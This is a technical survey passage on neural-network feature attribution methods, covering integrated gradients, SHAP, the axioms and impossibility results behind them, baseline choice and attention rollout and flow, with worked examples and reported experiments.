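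The proof requires derivatives to exist at almost every point of the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example where they don't. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the two features are equal all along the path, and the function has a kink wherever they are equal, so IG is undefined. Sundararajan and colleagues had required derivatives almost everywhere in the input space, which is a weaker condition. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) corrected their statement.

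Completeness lets developers check the numerical sum. If the scores do not add up to roughly $F(x) - F(x')$, the sum needs more points. Developers cannot use this check to judge whether the scores divide the total sensibly, because the proof of completeness does not require a straight path. Suppose the path for $x_1 x_2$ first raises $x_1$ from 0 to 2 and then raises $x_2$ from 0 to 3. The output stays at 0 during the first stage and rises to 6 during the second, so $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 6. Reversing the order gives 6 and 0. Both of these paths satisfy completeness, as does the straight path.

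### The Shapley value and SHAP

The Shapley value avoids choosing between these orders by averaging over all of them. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before it. For $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), the two orders give attributions of (0, 6) and (6, 0), which average to 3 for each feature, as with IG.

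The same calculation shows why the two methods disagree about $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), the example from the first section. On the straight path the features are $\alpha$ and $3\alpha$, so $x_1$ is always the smaller. The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and the IG scores are also 1 and 0. For the Shapley value, adding $x_1$ first leaves the output at 0, and adding $x_2$ then raises it to 1, so the increase is assigned to $x_2$. In the other order it is assigned to $x_1$, and averaging the two orders gives each feature a score of one half. The Shapley scores are equal because both features are needed to raise the output, while IG assigns the whole score to $x_1$ because it limits the output at every point of the path.

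The methods differ further when a feature is raised to a power. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ at (2, 2), with a zero baseline, the output is $2^{101}$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the Shapley value splits this equally between the features, because the output is zero if either is missing, while IG gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101. They find IG's division more equitable, since $x_1$ enters the product a hundred times. Someone who wants to know which features are necessary for a nonzero output might reasonably prefer the equal split.

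Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for images. An image 100 pixels square has 10,000 features if each pixel is a feature, so there are 10,000! orders in which to add them, and a single order takes about 10,000 runs of the model. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, approximates the Shapley value by sampling, or by treating blocks of pixels as features. It also has to specify what the model receives in place of an absent feature. The marginal version uses values from other examples, whatever the known features are, while the conditional version averages over values that are plausible given the known features.

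Suppose a loan model receives an applicant's age and years of employment. The marginal version may pair an age of 22 with thirty years of employment, and the model's output for that combination may mean little. The conditional version avoids impossible combinations, but it can give age a high score even if the model doesn't use it, because knowing someone's age changes their expected years of employment. The two versions generally agree only when the features are independent. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, while most software uses the marginal one because it is easier to compute.

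### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. They started from two requirements, sensitivity and implementation invariance, and added others to single out integrated gradients.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score |
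| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores |
| Dummy | A feature that the function does not depend on gets zero |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline |
| Symmetry preservation | Two features with interchangeable roles, equal in the input and equal in the baseline, get equal scores |

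The plain gradient fails sensitivity because of saturation, and guided backpropagation and DeconvNet fail it too. LRP and DeepLIFT fail implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

which give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, the output is 1. On the straight path the output stays at zero for the first half and then has gradients of 1 and −1, so IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT compares each unit's value at the input with its value at the baseline. In $f$, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 but its output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves everything below it and also gets 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the outer ReLU passes on its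 full change, and DeepLIFT gives 2 and −1.

An attribution method that fails this axiom can give different scores after two training runs that learn the same function. However, scores that satisfy the axiom cannot reflect how a network computes its output, which limits their use to anyone looking for mechanisms. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that DeepLIFT's standard rule approaches IG as its increments get smaller.

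The argument that IG is unique had two steps. Sundararajan and colleagues first cited Friedman's 2004 theorem on sharing a project's costs among its participants. Applied to networks, the theorem would mean that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. But they acknowledged that averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, also satisfy the axioms.

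Both steps had gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the theorem about costs does not carry over directly, because neural networks belong to a different class of functions. They repaired the argument by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. The methods that remain under this axiom are averages over paths on which each feature moves in one direction only.

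The second gap is in the use of the symmetry axiom, which applies only to two features whose values match each other in the input and also in the baseline. The original proof considered an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros. Lerma and Lucas constructed a method that follows the straight line where the axiom applies and bends elsewhere. They described their path as artificial and saw no reason to replace the straight line with it, but it still disproves the uniqueness claim.

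Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since proved several replacements. Each combines a set of candidate methods with conditions that only IG meets:

| Candidates | Conditions that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Methods that follow one path, with each feature moving in one direction | Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance |
| Methods that compare an input with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
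| Methods that compare an input with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy and a symmetric form of monotonicity |
| The same, for functions that equal their Taylor series | A rule for dividing products by their powers, and continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance requires that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match, not change the scores. It forces the path to keep the same shape for every baseline and input, which closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. Proportionality requires that when a model's output depends only on the sum of the features, the scores be proportional to the features' values. This rule is natural for investors who have paid into the same fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it makes less obvious sense for machine learning. Symmetric monotonicity requires that a feature with a steeper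 gradient everywhere get at least as much credit per unit of change. The last row assumes from the start that $x_1$ deserves 100/101 of the credit in the earlier example.

These proofs show exactly which assumptions lead to IG, but not whether those assumptions suit a particular purpose. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist. A forum post, *Interpretability*, defends IG partly because of its axioms but acknowledges that no attribution method has become the accepted standard. It also mentions more recent work that applies IG to features inside a network.

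### Choosing what absence looks like

None of the axioms specifies the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one for which the output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output. Many baselines meet this condition, and they can give different scores. For example, the function $x_1 x_2$ is zero at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3). At the input (2, 3), the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3 and 3 with the baseline (0, 0), 0 and 6 with (2, 0), and 6 and 0 with (0, 3).

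An unsuitable image can also produce a near-zero output. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a microscope, altered slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If it were the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, the map would contain traces of the microscope. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal. A black image and an image of random noise both meet these two conditions, but Sundararajan and colleagues chose black because it may give cleaner edges.

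With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for any pixel that is already black, so its score is zero however much the network depends on it. In a photograph of a black dog on snow, the darkest parts of the coat would score zero. Because the scores must still add up to the same total, all the credit or blame would go to other pixels, including the snow. A white baseline would give white pixels a score of zero instead. *IG2* (2024) cites the problem with black pixels as a reason to look beyond a fixed-colour baseline.

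With text, the usual baseline sets every token's embedding to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this by observing that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a zero vector stands for a word of no importance. With images, a black baseline is a valid input, and a photograph faded partway towards it is still recognisable as a photograph. But the zero vector does not correspond to any word, and neither do the points between it and the embedding for "key". The model only ever receives embeddings from its vocabulary, in training and in use, so IG adds up gradients at inputs where training never directly shaped the model's behaviour. Using a real token as the baseline would make the starting point valid, but the points halfway between two words would still not be words.

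Researchers have proposed many variants that change the baseline, the path or both. Sarpong and Commey list baselines including the average training example, a blurred version of the image and a paraphrase of the sentence. Another option is to compute IG with each of many training examples as the baseline and average the results, which makes the map less dependent on any one example. A black pixel can then get a score, because most of the baselines are not black at that position. The average still depends on which examples the user draws from, and *IG2* argues that comparing an image with unrelated images only contrasts their pixels.

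A counterfactual baseline is an input that resembles the original but belongs to another class, such as a scan of the same patient without the disease. *IG2* seeks a baseline that the model assigns to the other class, that looks like real data and that stays close to the input. The last condition rules out the altered microscope, which looks nothing like the photograph of the elephant. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) applies the idea to medicine. It takes the scores from a perfect counterfactual as the ideal and proves that, for sufficiently smooth models, the upper bound on the error shrinks as the baseline gets closer to that counterfactual. The actual error may not shrink with the bound, and the proof does not address whether the perfect counterfactual is the right comparison.

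Other variants keep the baseline but change the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise from points along it. Others use a path through increasingly blurred versions of the image, or one supplied by a generative model. All of these variants satisfy completeness as long as the path joins the baseline to the input, so completeness cannot help researchers choose between them. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the baseline and path with every map.

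### An impossibility theorem

Suppose a loan model gives an applicant's income a score of +1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity do not justify concluding from this score that a slightly higher income would raise the model's output.

Two functions of one feature show why. The first, $f(x) = x$, has a slope of 1 throughout. The second rises with a slope of 3 from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls with a slope of −1 to 1 at $x = 1$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, IG averages the slopes and gives both functions a score of 1 (for the second, $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 1$). But at $x = 1$, a small increase in the feature raises the first function and lowers the second, if each keeps its slope beyond that point.

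SHAP with the same baseline would also give 1 in both cases. With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so what the function does in between does not affect it. A score of zero is no more informative, since a function that rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 at $x = 1$ gets zero even though it is falling steeply at the input.

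Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this by treating the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about how the output changes when one feature varies within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, for example that the output rises with the feature and that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and decides whether to reject the first hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For any strategy that ignores the scores, the two add up to 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

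Both quantities refer to the worst case, meaning the lowest value over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that, for every attribution method that is complete and linear and for every rule the user might apply to its scores,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

So the user has no guarantee of doing better than guessing. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP both satisfy linearity.

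The theorem also requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the interval around the feature's current value, as a black image or a set of training examples usually does. Finally, the set of possible models must include functions that behave in the hypothesised way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet this condition.

The proof constructs the two models that the user cannot tell apart. It starts with one function that rises inside the interval and one that falls. It then bends each function outside the interval until its average output over the baseline gives a chosen score under completeness. Linearity extends the construction to many features, because the model can be a sum of such functions. The two models then have the same scores but opposite behaviour, so the rule has to treat them alike. The same construction can also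 produce models that behave identically near the input but have very different scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that used Shapley values to decide which eligibility criteria mattered. The study took a value close to zero to mean that the criterion had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit. Under the theorem, that conclusion does not follow without further assumptions about the model.

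The plain gradient does better at this task, reversing the usual ranking of the methods. For a small enough interval, it separates models that respond to a feature from models that barely do, with a specificity and sensitivity of 1, while the theorem still applies to IG and SHAP. Integrating from a distant baseline lets IG handle saturation, but it also mixes behaviour far from the input into the score. The gradient's success, however, depends on the interval being small enough, and a user may not know how small that is for a given network.

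### Experiments on eight datasets

Because a worst case might be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages, beginning with curves of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. For $n = 2$, an input of 1, and baselines with a mean of 0 and a mean square of one half, the slope at the input is $2a - 1$ and the score is $a/2 - 1$. The slope and the score have opposite signs whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 2, so a user who reads the direction of the effect from the sign of the score would be wrong about 29% of the time, even for a simple parabola.

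They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tabular, covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age. The other three contained images, namely MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). For each dataset they trained ten networks with different random seeds and picked 20 test examples. The image networks reached average accuracies of 99%, 90% and 80%, respectively, and the four tabular classifiers reached between 80% and 100%.

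For each example, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points. They used these outputs to find the true answers to two questions. The first was whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it did, which matters for recourse (advice on what to change to get a better decision). The second was whether the feature affected the output more than 80% of features did, which can help detect reliance on something irrelevant, such as a watermark. They then tried to answer both questions from the attribution scores, using 40 thresholds, and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Random guessing produces a diagonal line on such a plot.

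IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better than guessing, but in many cases they were not. On the images, all the methods were close to guessing. IG generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to zero, which was the average value in the tabular data. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a user could not have known this in advance. The results were similar when they varied the features by anything from 1% to 50% of their range.

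The networks in these experiments came from ordinary training on real data, which suggests that the theorem matters beyond specially built functions. The image results are harder to interpret because Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten randomly chosen pixels per image, each on its own, while people usually read a heat map as a statement about regions. A map could be useless for predicting the effect of one pixel and still mark the right part of the picture. Even the gradient was uninformative in the image tests, although it measures exactly how the output responds to a very small change in each pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tables were closer to linear.

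### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies when IG or SHAP is used to predict the effect of a small change in a feature. It does not show that the scores are wrong as an account of the difference between the input and the baseline. In the two-function example, both outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, so a score of 1 is correct in both cases. The two investments illustrated this distinction between sensitivity and contribution. When several features interact, however, completeness determines only their total contribution, and how that total is divided among them depends on the path. IG therefore measures a precisely defined quantity that few users would think to ask for.

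Because the guarantee must hold for every model in a rich class, assumptions that shrink the class can restore it. A linear model behaves the same way far from the input as near it, so the usual attribution methods recover its behaviour. Their scores can still mislead users who want to learn about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise and a second records only the noise. The best linear model subtracts the second from the first, and both IG and SHAP give the second sensor a non-zero score. That score is faithful to the model, but a scientist might wrongly take it as evidence that the second sensor measures the signal.

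Few neural networks are close to linear, so the important question is how simple a model must be for an explanation to be informative. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) addresses this using learning theory. It defines an explanation as informative if the functions that fit both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex set than those that fit the prediction alone, where complexity is measured by how well a set of functions can match random labels. By this standard, even the gradient is uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable, because the function can behave almost arbitrarily a short distance from the input. The gradient becomes informative if we also know that the model's gradients and curvature are small. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for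 shallow ones.

This seems harsher on the gradient than the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, but the two groups address different questions. The gradient can answer a question about a very small change and still reveal almost nothing about the function as a whole. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could vouch that a model is smooth, or show that an explanation holds over a whole region around the input. They did not analyse IG separately. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) raises a different problem, arguing that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

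Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within an interval, a user can run the model at random points in that interval and see whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than some known rate $L$, a change of size $\varepsilon$ cannot occur at one isolated point, so random samples will eventually find it. With $n$ samples, they show that this test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

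$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, an interval of $\delta = 0.05$ and a change of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs of the model detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs. That is practical for one well-defined question about a small model, but no one could test every combination of pixels in a photograph this way.

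IG can still help researchers decide which questions are worth that effort. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, it gave the word "charles" a high score as a cue for a yes-or-no answer. A developer can test that by replacing the name and running the model again. In a chemistry model, several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not distinguish those atoms.

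## Attention weights and attention rollout

A transformer computes attention weights whenever it runs, so using them requires no backward pass, unlike gradient methods, and no baseline, unlike integrated gradients. The weights are also easy to read as shares of importance, such as 0.7 for "key" and 0.1 for "cabinets". In 2020, Abnar and Zuidema considered plotting them the simplest and most widespread way to interpret a model's decisions. By then, language researchers had been arguing for a year about whether the weights explain anything.

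### The dispute over raw attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks, which read text word by word and were the usual language models before transformers. The network turns each word into a vector that also reflects the surrounding words. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the network makes its prediction from the average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

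Neither expectation held up well. The weights correlated only weakly with the gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. Shuffling the weights between words often barely changed the output. For each text, Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction nearly the same, and they usually found some. Suppose a network classifies a film review as negative with most of its weight on "dreadful". If it makes the same prediction with most of its weight on "the", the original weights don't show that "dreadful" was decisive.

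This can happen because the network mixes the words before the attention layer, so the vector at "the" may already contain information about "dreadful". Moving weight between vectors with similar contents changes little. The result is therefore evidence against treating the weight on a vector as the weight on the word at that position, but the attention layer could still be doing useful work.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Their main objection was that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately and left the rest of the network unchanged, so no trained network had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This was harder, and it worked better on some datasets than others. They also tried giving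 every word equal attention weight. On some datasets this hardly reduced accuracy, so attention contributed little there, and those datasets can't settle whether it explains predictions. In another test, they gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word on its own. It performed better with the original weights than with the adversarial ones, which suggests that the original weights had gained useful information from training.

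They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't refute the first. That seems right when the second explanation comes from a different network, because two networks can reach the same answer from different words. But the weights could still be unfaithful to the network they came from.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and recomputed the output. This usually changed the output more than removing a random weight did, but it seldom changed the predicted class. They then removed weights from largest to smallest until the class changed. Ordering the weights by their gradients, or by gradient times weight, usually required fewer removals. Attention was therefore a noisy guide to importance, and a worse one than gradients.

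Bastings and Filippova (2020) concluded in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that someone who wants to know which words mattered to a model's prediction should use a saliency method, because it takes the whole network into account, while attention weights describe a single step of its computation.

### Tracing attention back to the input

Every layer of a transformer mixes information across positions, so a weight on the "cabinets" position in a late layer is no longer a weight on the word itself. Attention rollout is meant to trace the weights back through the layers to the input words.

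It starts by averaging each layer's attention matrices over the heads. Row $i$ of the averaged matrix $W$ contains the weights with which position $i$ draws on every position. The residual connection also carries each vector forward unchanged, so rollout treats the updated vectors as $V + WV = (W + I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

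Rollout then multiplies these matrices, with the top layer on the left:

$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

For Abnar and Zuidema's classifier, the row of $R$ that belongs to CLS is the finished map, with one score for each token. An example with two tokens and two layers shows how far it can differ from raw attention:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

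Adding the identity and halving gives

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.62 & 0.38 \\ 0.41 & 0.59 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the top layer alone, the first position has weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so the second token looks four times as important as the first. Rollout gives 0.62 and 0.38, which reverses the order. Two routes connect the first position at the top to the first token at the bottom. The route that stays at the first position has a weight of $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. The route through the second position has a weight of $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$, and the two add up to 0.62. Multiplying the matrices sums the weights of all such routes for any number of layers.

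The result depends heavily on how rollout treats the residual connection. Multiplying $W_2$ by $W_1$ without adding the identity gives 0.48 and 0.52, which puts the second token slightly ahead. The factor of 0.5 amounts to assuming that, in every layer, the vector carried forward and the update from the attention block are equally large. In a trained network, one may be much larger than the other, and rollout doesn't measure either.

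### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which uses the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the chosen position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so attention flow uses the smallest weight along a route, whereas rollout multiplies the weights.

In the example, the direct route from the first position to the first token has capacities of 0.6 and 0.9, so it can carry 0.6. The other route has capacities of 0.4 and 0.2 and can carry 0.2, so the first token scores 0.8. The second token scores $0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5$. The scores sum to more than 1 because each is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available. In deeper networks the routes share pipes, so adding up the routes would count some capacity twice, and a maximum-flow algorithm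 is needed to calculate the total.

Doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by 4 for attention rollout and by 16 for attention flow. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) judged flow too computationally demanding to evaluate on large language models.

### Agreement with word removal and gradients

To test the two methods on the singular-or-plural task, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word in turn with a token that stands for an unknown word, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They ranked the tokens by this effect and by the attention they received from CLS, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. The averages over 2,000 test sentences were:

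| Scores taken at | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow both do far better than raw attention at the final layer, but raw attention at the first layer, where the words have not yet mixed, nearly matches them with a score of 0.69. The pattern is similar when the methods are compared against input gradients. Raw attention scores 0.46 at the final layer and 0.53 at the first, while rollout scores 0.54 and flow 0.61 at the final layer. A user who plotted the first layer's weights for this small classifier would therefore have lost very little, although with rollout the user doesn't need to know which layer to plot.

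The test is also sensitive to the rank of a single token. In the first layer, rollout differs from raw attention only by the added identity, which raises CLS's own score and leaves the other tokens in the same order. The correlation still falls from 0.69 to 0.32, and only the change in CLS's rank can explain the drop. Some of rollout's improvement in higher layers may simply reflect a decline in CLS's share of its own map.

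Agreement also varied a lot between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.24 around rollout's 0.71. In one correctly classified sentence, about an "article" on large "systems", both methods gave high scores to the subject and to the distractor. In a misclassified one, both highlighted a plural noun that was not the subject, and changing that noun to a singular one flipped the prediction. The misclassified sentence is the more useful case because the change confirmed that the highlighted noun was a cause of the error.

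The results did not carry over well to a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema correlated the scores with input gradients on 100 examples, using DistilBERT (a compressed version of the language model BERT) trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. At the final layer, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, too low for the ranking to matter much.

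### What the product leaves out

Attention weights control how much of each vector a head uses, but the head first multiplies that vector by two learned matrices, the value and output projections. If these projections turn the vector at "cabinets" into something close to zero, even a weight of 0.9 on it adds almost nothing to the head's output. Rollout would still give that position 45% of the credit, because it halves the attention weight and assigns the other half to the residual connection. It also ignores the normalisation steps and the MLP blocks, which can amplify or erase what attention has brought in.

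Averaging the heads discards more information. Suppose one of the eight heads in a layer carries the grammatical number of the subject and puts all its weight on "key", while the other seven put all their weight on the full stop. The averaged weight on "key" is 0.125, even if the prediction depends only on the first head. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity. They note that rollout can also follow each head separately, but doing so requires further assumptions because the MLP blocks mix the heads' outputs between layers.

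Rollout also does not depend on the predicted class. The attention weights are the same whichever logit the user wants to explain, so "singular" and "plural" get identical maps. The scores are also all positive, so a high score for "systems" in the example above might mean that the word pushed the network toward the answer or away from it.

Most current language models are decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias rollout and flow towards the start of the text. For example, in a three-token decoder whose heads attend equally to every available position, the first token has 32% of the credit in the last position's rollout after two layers and 94% after twelve. The first position can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there, while later positions keep passing some of theirs back.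 Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before applying either method to a decoder.

### Why the rows become alike

Even without a mask, a long product of such matrices tends to lose information. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analyse this with a result from the theory of Markov chains. They use the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how different the rows of a matrix are. For a matrix $P$ with rows $p_i$ that each add up to 1, it is

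$$\kappa(P) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|$$

The coefficient is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no overlap. In the two-token example, the rows of $A_1$ are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), so its coefficient is 0.7. The coefficient of $A_2$ is 0.3, and that of the rollout matrix $R$ is 0.21, the product of the two. This equality always holds for two tokens, but with more tokens the product is an upper bound on the coefficient of $R$.

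Biccari and colleagues prove that when the coefficient $\kappa$ is small, every row of $R$ is close to the average row. For $d$ tokens, the absolute differences between any row and the average sum to at most $2\kappa(d-1)/d$. The map for CLS is then almost the same as the map for any other position. Such a map can still be uneven, because the theorem bounds only how much the rows differ from each other. In the three-token decoder, for example, the rows converge on a profile that gives nearly all the weight to the first token.

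They measured the coefficient in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. The networks were about equally accurate at every depth, accounting for around 69% of the variation in age.

Much of this convergence may come from rollout's own convention. If every position in a layer had the same attention weights, only the $0.5\,I$ term would make the rows differ, and the coefficient would halve with each layer, to 0.125 after 3 layers and about 0.000001 after 20. These values are not far below the measured ones. With a residual weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the coefficient would still be 0.12 after 20 layers. The measurements also come from a matrix averaged over the whole test set, and averaging can hide differences between rows that exist for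 individual people.

The shared profile depends on training. Its distance from a uniform profile was 0.13 to 0.16 in trained networks and about 0.02 in untrained ones. To see whether the profile also reflects what the predictions depend on, Biccari and colleagues compared it with GradientExplainer, which approximates SHAP by averaging gradients over many baselines. On average, the two methods shared 50% to 78% of their six highest-ranked measurements, depending on network depth, compared with about 8% expected by chance. But their rankings of all 72 measurements were almost uncorrelated. Biccari and colleagues didn't change any inputs to test which ranking was better. They say rollout describes how attention spreads information between tokens and advise against reading it as a faithful attribution.

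### Results on larger language models

The comparison by Deiseroth and colleagues looks the worst for rollout. Their own method, AtMan, reduces the attention paid to one token in every layer and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes, which takes one run of the model per token. They tested it on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, using questions whose answers appear in a given paragraph. Precision was high if most of a map's total score fell on the words of the answer. AtMan reached 73.7% precision, integrated gradients 49.5% and rollout 23.1%.

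On photographs, with a 6-billion-parameter model that takes images and text and the outline of an object as the target, precision was 65.5% for AtMan, 60.5% for integrated gradients and 43.6% for rollout. Rollout did worse than a map that gave every part of the image the same score, which would have got about 56% because the outlined objects covered that much of the image on average. Deiseroth and colleagues saw large artefacts in rollout's maps at the last two image patches and suspected that the decoder's mask caused them. Leaving out the last patch improved the scores but left that part of the image unexplained.

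There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Deiseroth and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, and they had to adapt rollout to a type of model it was not designed for. They also compared the maps with human labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg rule out as a test of faithfulness. A model might find the answer through words elsewhere in the paragraph. On text, though, rollout's 23.1% was well above chance, since the answer made up only about 2% of the words, but it was still far behind the other methods.

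In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied whether an open model can stand in for a closed one whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. They removed one sentence at a time from prompts that pair a passage with a yes-or-no question, and measured how the model's preference between the two answers changed. They did this for eleven models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini, and computed attention scores for the five open models they ran themselves.

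For a typical pair of open models, one model's rollout scores accounted for 86% of the variance in the other's. But one model's rollout scores accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in another's removal effects, and for 6.3% in the best case, while one model's removal effects accounted for 40% of the variance in another's. Averaging the attention weights predicted removal effects about as badly as rollout did. Rollout was also almost uncorrelated with the average attention weights in the same model, so a claim about what a model "attends to" depends on how one combines the layers.

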